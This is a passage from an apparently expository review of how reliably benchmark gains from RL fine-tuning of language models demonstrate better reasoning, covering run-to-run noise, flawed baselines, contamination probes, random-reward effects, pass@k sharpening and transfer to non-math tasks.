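Averaging several answers lowers the threshold much further, but mainly when combined with pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring near 50% need to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Pairing alone or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, because each leaves one kind of noise largely unchanged. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

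The benefit should be greatest for closely related models, the kind researchers studying RL fine-tuning normally compare. In Wang's comparison of two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, the question noise left after pairing was only about a sixth of the answer noise. Averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

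Even with a correct threshold, researchers are more likely to get a false positive when they run many tests. If a method does nothing and they test it on six independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one result looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. It also estimates how many questions a comparison needs. Without pairing, researchers would need roughly 3,100 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 75% to 78%. That is about six times as many questions as MATH-500 has.

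### Re-running published models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the two small tests, AIME and AMC.

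The upper figure of 15 points is hard to reconcile with the formula. On 30 problems with independent answers, the standard deviation between runs cannot be above 9.1 points, apart from sampling error in the estimate. A later table in the same paper has no value above 8.9 for AIME 2024, and most of its values for MATH-500 are below 2. The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs. Still, even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than many published gains.

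Other settings also moved the scores:

- Temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, changed a model's average score by up to 15 points.
- Top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, changed it by up to 8 points.
- On five computer clusters with different hardware, the AIME 2024 score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 6.
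- Two evaluation programs gave one model the same AIME score, 26.6%, and another model 22.2% and 17.7%. With three runs each, chance could explain the second difference.

The paper recommends running small benchmarks at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested published models this way, with ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on larger benchmarks. The models below all began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill), a small model that DeepSeek trained by SFT on the outputs of its larger R1. Other groups then fine-tuned it with RL. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

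| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The paper finds no significant improvement for Open-RS3 or STILL-3, modest ones for II-Thought and FastCuRL, and a robust one only for DeepScaleR. Part of its argument is that the gains on AIME 2024 lie within the range of the starting model's single runs. That test is too strict, because the mean of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points has a standard error of about 2.3 from answer noise, so the gain on these 30 problems is probably not due to chance alone.

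But the gain falls to 1.7 points on AIME 2025, well within the noise. Tu and colleagues later ran both models 32 times on AIME 2024 and found a difference of only 0.3 points. The conclusion about STILL-3 therefore seems right, although the overlap between single runs was a poor reason for it. DeepScaleR's improvement is much better supported, with gains on the two AIME sets of 8.3 and 8.0 points in the first study and 7.4 and 6.5 in the second.

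RL fine-tuning also did better when it started from a model without such distillation. Three RL recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain far larger than the noise, though still below the 82.9% of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Open Reasoner Zero, trained with RL from Qwen2.5-7B, beat Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that model on five of six benchmarks. The evidence that RL adds little thus concerns a particular group of small models already trained on reasoning examples.

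### Unequal baselines

More runs reduce noise, but they don't correct other errors in the starting score. If the evaluation cuts off the starting model's answers or parses them incorrectly, the measured gain will be too large.

In an extreme case from *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), the training reward accepted an answer only in the form "Answer: X". The starting model scored 3.5% under that rule, but 43.4% when the researchers scored the same outputs by their meaning. Training that taught the model only to write "Answer:" could therefore have produced a gain of about 40 points. Lyu compared public answer checkers on multiple-choice tests and found that, for identical outputs, the largest and smallest gains across checkers differed by a median of 15 points.

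In their 2025 audit, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely read papers. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in the model's official release or in *A Sober Look*. In most of the papers the starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when it was measured better. They suggest several causes, including poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures, short token limits and prompts with no worked examples to show the expected format.

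*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The difference is about half of the 28.8-point gain that *Spurious Rewards* reported from rewarding correct answers.

The audit did not re-run the trained models, so a better evaluation might have raised their scores too and left the gains intact. For this model, that seems unlikely to be fully true. *Spurious Rewards* reported a final score of about 78%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues' more careful setup gave other RL-trained versions of the same model 76.5% to 79.4%. The better setup apparently helped the starting model far more than the trained ones, and a gain of 12 to 15 points remained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the *Spurious Rewards* experiment and also concluded that the initial accuracy was probably an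 underestimate. Training still raised this Qwen model's score, including with random rewards.

The number of attempts can also differ between the evaluations before and after training. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A paper that compared pass@1 before training with pass@8 after training could therefore report a 64-point gain even if the model had not changed. Tu and colleagues describe such mismatches, usually less extreme, as a recurring pattern in the literature. As part of a proposed reporting standard, they ask researchers to give both models the same number of samples and to plot accuracy against that number.

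They also re-evaluated published models using one checker, one family of prompts and 32 answers per question. The table compares some of their AIME 2024 results with the originally reported scores. The last column is each model's gain over its starting model under the same protocol.

| Model | Reported | Standardised | Starting model, standardised | Gain, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.70 | 30.94 | 31.15 | −0.21 |
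| STILL-3 | 39.33 | 31.46 | 31.15 | +0.31 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.10 | 38.54 | 31.15 | +7.39 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.13 | 45.62 | 31.15 | +14.47 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.00 | 51.56 | 15.62 | +35.94 |

Open-RS3's reported score is almost 16 points too high by this measure, more than three times the standard deviation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found between its runs. One lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the gap by itself, but different settings or selection from many checkpoints could. Under equal conditions, Open-RS3 is no better than the model it started from.

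Of the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, the reported score was higher than the standardised one in eight and lower in six. DAPO-Qwen-32B did slightly better in the standardised run. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning's reported score was 8.7 points higher than the standardised one on Minerva Math but 6.4 points lower on AMC 2023. Some of the original papers used different metrics or sampling settings, so the differences have several causes and don't measure exaggeration. In the last two rows, large gains remain under a fair comparison, including one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started from R1-Distill.

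It is less obvious what a fair comparison should hold constant. Tu and colleagues use the same settings for each model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model separately, since a shared setting may happen to suit one of them. They also found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their usual chat format, while some base models may do better with no special prompt. Matching the settings shows whether the new model is better when used in the same way. A claim about improved ability also needs to pass a harder test, in which the settings are tuned separately for each model to check whether training achieved anything that a better prompt would not have.

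### Variation between training runs

All of these checks apply to a model that has already been trained. They are enough for someone deciding whether to use that model, but a researcher who claims that a training method works also has to consider what would happen if the training were repeated, which evaluating one model repeatedly cannot show.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version of it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using three training seeds for each. The modified method's pass@1 on AIME was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's with the first seed, 1.0 higher with the second and 0.5 lower with the third. The second seed was the paper's main experiment, so reporting that run alone would have shown a small improvement. The modified method's pass@256 was higher with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points.

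Three runs can be enough for a large and steady effect. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one on 14 benchmarks and finds gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points in three runs. The mean is 3.15 and its standard error is 0.35. With only three differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 1.64 to 4.65 points. This interval covers variation from repeated training but not question noise, because it treats the 14 benchmarks as fixed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately, listing the gain for each training seed and estimating the error from having a limited set of problems.

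Both papers pair runs by seed, which reduces noise if a seed that favours one method also favours the other. This worked in *The Illusion of Diversity*, where the gains varied much less than the separate scores would suggest. In the visual reasoning paper, the gains varied slightly more than expected from the separate scores. Sharing a seed evidently does not guarantee the reduction in noise that comes from sharing questions.

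Agent training seems to be noisier. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated three nearly identical RL runs, and their average scores were within about 2 points of each other. The paper reports a gain of about 5 points from RL, which training noise probably does not explain, but a 2-point gain in the same setup would be weak evidence of improvement.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised training to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. RL fine-tuning may vary less, and three runs are too few to estimate the typical spread well. The 95% interval for the standard deviation here runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. *DyJR* (2026),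 an RL paper that also used three runs per method, does not present its comparison as a formal significance test for the same reason.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of training runs needed per method. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, researchers need about

2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ )²

Detecting a 6.3-point difference for the Greek model, where σ is 4.4 points, would take 11 runs of each method. RL results averaged over several benchmarks can vary much less between runs. *QLPO* (2026) tests a method for shortening a model's answers and finds standard deviations of about 0.5 points over three training runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. With that much variation, six runs of each method would be enough to detect a 1-point difference. Detecting the paper's own difference in accuracy,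 69.0% against 68.7% for GRPO, would take nearly 60 runs of each. The paper claims no improvement in accuracy, and bases its argument for the method on answers that were 27% shorter.

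## Does a higher score show better reasoning?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 is too large to be noise, but it could have causes other than better reasoning. The model may have seen the test questions before and become better at recalling their answers. The test may be so similar to the training problems that a higher score is little evidence of improvement on other problems. Or training may only have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same gain, and some weaken the claim that RL improves reasoning much more than others.

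### Testing for memorised questions

AI companies rarely publish the text they trained a model on, so outsiders usually can't search it for test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduced a partial-prompt probe that needs only the model. Researchers cut off the end of a question and let the model continue the text. They check whether the continuation reproduces the missing words exactly, and whether it contains the right answer to the full question.

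One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and solved it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, given the same words, made up a different question about divisors and answered that.

Tu and colleagues showed several models the first 80% of each question and counted how often the continuation contained the right answer.

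| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.8% | 0.0% |

The Qwen2.5 models came out before AIME 2025 took place, so they can't have trained on its questions. Still, these figures alone don't prove contamination, because AIME is much harder than MATH-500 and because the last fifth of a question may contain nothing essential, in which case a good model could solve the problem without having seen it before.

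Reproducing a question's exact wording is much stronger evidence of memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500, 42.2% of AMC, 20.0% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8% of MATH-500 and none of the AMC or AIME questions. Given 80% of the text, however, even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025, probably because many AIME questions end in stock phrases. Tu and colleagues also ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed fewer of these than Llama (12.5% against 19.9%), so its advantage on the math benchmarks evidently doesn't come from a general ability to complete questions.

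A low score on this probe doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because a model trained on a reworded or translated version might fail to reproduce the original text. But results do differ between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B completed only 0.4% of Minerva Math problems when given the first 60% of each, so verbatim memory is an unlikely explanation for the gain that Huang and colleagues' training produced there.

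Contamination should raise the starting model's score too, because that model had seen the same questions. It therefore inflates the gain from RL fine-tuning only if the training makes the model produce memorised answers more often. Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that this can happen.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The paper's first version, which Chandak and colleagues quote, also reported gains of 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 16.4 points from rewarding answers only for their format.

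Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but their effects don't quite cancel out because GRPO limits the size of each update, a step called clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, GRPO ignores any reward that would push a token's probability further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 times its previous value, but still applies rewards that push the probability back towards that range.

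*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives two examples. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm pushes it back from both. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, it never crosses the upper limit, and the only systematic push is upwards. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become even more likely.

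Random rewards can therefore strengthen a habit the model already has, and researchers mainly disagree about which habit raised the score. Shao and colleagues point to "code reasoning", in which the model writes its solution as a program without running it. Under spurious rewards, the frequency of code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%, and Qwen2.5-Math models tend to be more accurate when they use it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that the habit is recalling memorized answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could write code-like text while recalling an answer.

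*Reasoning or Memorization?* generated new arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps to separate memory from mathematical ability. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones. Rewarding accuracy steadily improved the model, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The paper concludes that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains why random rewards raise scores on MATH-500.

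That conclusion seems too strong, because the expressions differ from the MATH-500 problems in more than their novelty. One has the answer 6490.42220471333, and writing code without running it may not help much in computing that. AIME 2025 is more similar to the older competition tests, and Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished there too. But AIME 2025 is also harder than MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization either.

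Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which suggested that the effect was peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later replaced the training questions with random tokens and decided each reward by a coin toss. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B alike, the results depended sharply on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompts contained no real question, so the models had nothing specific to recall during training. The instruction apparently brought out a general way of working that the random updates could reinforce.

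*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account because its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This reply is weak because the concern is mainly about the test questions. Gupta and Joshi describe another position, in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and gains depend on the strength of the starting model. They consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

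Part of the apparent gain in *Spurious Rewards* also came from a starting score that understated the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the gain only brought the model up to what it could already do without that format. Shao and colleagues themselves later reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a "spurious prompt", with no training, improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

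Taken at face value, the two main results imply that only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding the right answers. If a new method raises a Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score by 20 points, researchers therefore need a random-reward control before they can attribute the gain to the method's reward. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Gains on questions written after the model was trained are much stronger evidence that RL improves reasoning. DeepScaleR's gains on AIME 2025, for example, can't come from remembering that year's contest.

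### Tests that resemble the training set

New questions can still be a weak test if they closely resemble the training questions. To measure this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions. They call the second copy an oracle and compare both on the test. If A_train and A_test are the two copies' accuracies, the Oracle Performance Gap is

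OPG = (A_test − A_train) / A_test

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.80% before RL fine-tuning, 74.04% after training on the training questions and 74.00% after training on the test questions. The relative gap between the last two scores is (74.00 − 74.04)/74.00, or −0.05%, so training on the test questions gave no advantage. The model's results were similar on all four main benchmarks, which include DeepScaleR (here the problem set) and HeadQA (healthcare exam questions).

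| Benchmark | Before | RL on 10% of training set | RL on full training set | RL on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

On its own, a gap near zero could mean either that the test can't separate generalisation from pattern matching or that the model has generalised well. Chen and colleagues interpret it the first way, and they found similarly small gaps with another RL algorithm and with a Llama model. The second explanation is also possible, because a student who had really learned algebra from one set of exercises should do about as well on a second set as a student who had practised on the second set.

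It may also be small because RL is a poor way to memorise answers. GRPO doesn't give the model the correct answers, and a question on which every attempt fails provides no training signal. After training on the MATH test questions, the oracle still got 26% of them wrong, so its score is not an upper limit on what memorisation could achieve.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with SFT, where the relative gap on MATH was 34.58%. The model scored 64.20% after SFT on the test set and 42.00% after SFT on training questions with worked solutions. But it scored 68.80% before any fine-tuning, so SFT seems to have damaged it in both cases, which makes SFT an awkward standard of comparison.

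As the 10% column shows, training on a tenth of the MATH questions produced 4.84 of the 5.24 points gained with the full training set. The model probably learned something that applies to nearly all the questions, such as a better way of setting out an answer, rather than many separate techniques. On GSM8K, however, a tenth of the training set produced almost none of the gain.

Chen and colleagues ran three further tests to find out how far the learning extends. In the difficulty test, they divided the MATH problems into five levels and trained a separate model on each. The models' averages over all five levels were nearly identical, but the models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, while those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Each model was also tested on the questions it had trained on, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect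 of practice. It does show that models with similar averages can differ greatly on individual levels.

The distribution test used 2,000 closely related training problems and five test sets of 80 problems each, at increasing distances in meaning from the training problems. From the nearest set to the farthest, the 7-billion-parameter model's score changed by +7.25, +6.50, +5.00, +1.25 and −2.50 points. The change for a 3-billion-parameter model fell from +2.25 to −3.75 points. A drop of 2.5 points on 80 problems is equivalent to two questions, so the negative results are weak evidence of the collapse the paper describes. The steady decline in both models is better evidence, and it suggests that the benefit of training on a narrow set fades with distance, but it leaves open whether the benefit becomes a loss.

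The counterfactual test changed a mathematical rule in each problem and required the model to use the new one. For example, a problem might require addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.80% on ordinary problems and 41.20% on the altered ones, where it sometimes applied the familiar rule instead of the new one. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. The result is good evidence that the model relies on familiar procedures. But it doesn't show that RL caused the problem, because it doesn't compare the model before and after training.

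A small OPG weakens the common argument that, because the test questions were new to the model, it must have learned to reason more generally, but it doesn't cast doubt on the improvement on MATH-like questions.

### More frequent answers or new ones

RL fine-tuning sharpens a model when it makes correct answers more frequent without adding any that the model couldn't produce before. Researchers can't detect sharpening from a single-attempt score, so they give the base and fine-tuned models many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

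Suppose a model produces n answers to a question and c of them are right. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those answers, and C(n − c, k) of the choices contain only wrong ones. The estimated chance that at least one of the k is right is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5%, and pass@32 is 1 − C(95, 32)/C(100, 32), or about 86%. Treating the success rate as exactly 5% would give a pass@32 of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. On average, this shortcut gives too low a value, while the estimator above is correct.

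Suppose a test has two such questions, and training raises the first to 90 right answers out of 100 but lowers the second to none. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@32 falls from 86% to 50%. The trained model is much more reliable on the first question but can no longer solve the second.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters, sampling up to 1,024 answers per question. In mathematics, programming and problems that include images, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows results over the course of one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

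| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points. The fall is probably real, because the standard error of a score near 69% on 821 questions is about 1.6 points. Most of the fall came late in training. Another algorithm in the paper, Reinforce++, raised pass@256 slightly, so RL evidently does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

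Results on individual problems are similar. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers. The probabilities were relatively high, like those of the starting model's own more typical responses, but they checked only two AIME problems.

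Pass@k can detect new abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its starting model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. This makes it less likely that they found no new abilities from RL only because the starting model's scores were already too high to improve on.

Guessing is a more serious worry, because an AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, and a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME, the starting model had a valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. But valid solutions are not always easy to recognise. One response that the paper prints as correct uses the right formula but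 gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 when adding four numbers, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right.

Contamination could also make the starting model seem able to solve more problems than it can, since one of its many attempts may be a memorised answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in Llama and in programming, where a program has to pass unit tests.

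### Problems the starting model never solved

Many small models can solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts, so those tests leave little room to observe a new ability. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of problems that such models had failed to solve.

The researchers began with 53,682 problems from two RL training sets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept only problems with whole-number answers, to avoid errors by the answer checker. They then removed problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in 16 attempts, sampled the rest, and kept those for which GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini-high reproduced the reference answer. Finally, they had each of a large group of models with up to 8 billion parameters answer each remaining problem 1,024 times. There were 181 problems on which at least one model failed, and 41 on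 which every starting model failed.

For each starting model, the benchmark uses only problems that the model failed in all 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues define the expansion rate as the share of problems that the trained model solves and the starting model doesn't. Because the starting model solves none of these problems, the expansion rate equals the trained model's pass@1024. DeepScaleR-1.5B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, two RL-trained models with large gains on ordinary tests, did poorly. Two newer Qwen3 models did better, which the paper tentatively attributes to training data that more closely resembles these problems.

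The paper counts every solved problem as an expansion of ability. This overcounts, because a model that fails 1,024 times may still be able to solve the problem. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 2,000, it has a 60% probability of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 40% probability of succeeding at least once in a second round of 1,024. Some problems would therefore look newly solved even if training had changed nothing, and running a second round with the starting model would show how many.

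The selection process is also biased against the RL-trained models. Several of them were used to choose the 181 problems, so some problems may be in the full set because those models failed them. This bias doesn't affect the 41 problems in the same way, since they were selected using only starting models. The low scores are still evidence against large new abilities, but they don't precisely measure how much RL added.

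### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Pass@k can give credit for luck when a model gets hundreds of attempts and only the final number is checked. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, avoided this by using two puzzles, each with a single best solution, so a program could check the whole solution as well as the final number.

In the activity-scheduling puzzle, the model chooses as many activities as possible without overlapping times. In the other, it finds the longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising values that can be picked from a list without changing their order. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, and the answer is its length, 3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with rewards only for the right number, then tested on lists of lengths that weren't in the training set.

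On the scheduling puzzle, pass@256 for the complete solution rose from about 14% to 64%. Pass@256 for the number alone fell slightly, because the starting model could already produce almost every small number within 256 tries. Checking only the number would have suggested that the range of problems the model could solve had narrowed slightly, even though it expanded greatly when measured by complete solutions.

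On the subsequence puzzle, by contrast, the model became better at giving the right length but remained poor at identifying the subsequence, and it soon stopped writing out its reasoning. Alam and Rastogi conclude that it had learned shortcuts. They support this with a statistical model that predicts the trained model's answers from features of the list, such as how often the values rise. The features explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and essentially none in the starting model's.

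This second argument is weaker than it looks. Some of the features come from patience sorting, a procedure that can compute the exact length, so a model that solved the puzzle properly should give answers that are just as predictable. The model's failure to name the subsequence is better evidence of a shortcut. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the complete sequence, the model's most common sequence was right on about 42% of puzzles, up from about 8%, so the shortcut came at least partly from what they had chosen to reward.

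Other researchers have applied the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems with chain-of-thought pass@k (CoT-pass@k), which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are valid. Tu and colleagues report that RLVR often shows larger gains on this measure than on pass@k. That fits the suspicion that some of the starting model's correct answers after many attempts are lucky. But judging the reasoning brings back the errors that answer checkers were meant to avoid, and the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

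### Evidence that RL can add abilities

The main counterexample to sharpening is ProRL, a 2025 recipe that trains for much longer than usual, penalises distance from a reference model and periodically resets that reference. According to Tu and colleagues, the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the starting model was weakest. This model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, is the same one that did badly on MATH-Beyond. The two findings can both be right, because long training may make some kinds of task solvable without helping much on competition problems that the starting model almost never solves.

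Changing the reward can also help. GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that were already likely, which can lead to sharpening. Tu and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra reward for unlikely correct solutions, together with more training, improved theorem proving over multiple attempts. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* also reports a higher pass@256 with a modified GRPO than with ordinary GRPO. This shows that narrowing depends on the algorithm, but not that the model went beyond its starting point.

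*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers cleaner evidence, because the models could not have memorised its arithmetic expressions. After training with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its starting model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. Sixteen attempts are much easier to beat than the 1,024 used in other studies, and the paper suggests that Qwen learned to apply single-step arithmetic it already knew to longer calculations. Many people would still call that better reasoning, even though the individual steps were not new to the model.

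The evidence for sharpening comes mostly from small open models and fairly short runs. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models from much larger runs would overtake the starting model. Their results are a reason to doubt that a higher pass@1 implies new abilities, but they don't establish a limit on what RL can do.

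Even if RL only sharpens a model, users still get most of the practical benefit. Someone who asks a question once is better off when the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 28%, even if the starting model would have found the answer somewhere in 256 attempts. Without an answer key, that person would also have to work out which of the 256 was right. Sharpening counts as improved reasoning if that means solving problems more reliably. To show that RL lets a model solve problems it previously could not, researchers need to give both models many attempts at fresh problems, with some check that the solutions are sound.

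## Do gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks?

Developers who train a model on mathematics usually hope it will also improve at other tasks, or at least not get worse. A suite of only mathematics tests can't measure performance on those other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, and several later papers report attempts to reproduce or explain their results.

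### The original comparison

Huan and colleagues first evaluated more than 20 open models that other teams had trained for reasoning. Their 12 benchmarks covered mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams), and what they call non-reasoning tasks. The non-reasoning benchmarks are CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in a conversation; MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions; and HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual content from invented content.

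In their detailed results for 15 models, all nine SFT models got worse overall on the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models improved. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, did about as badly as the SFT model LIMO-32B. But all six RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had already learned to follow instructions and so had more room to get worse. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model.

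Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with long written reasoning ("think") and another on solutions without it ("no-think"). For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

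| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT, think | SFT, no-think | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
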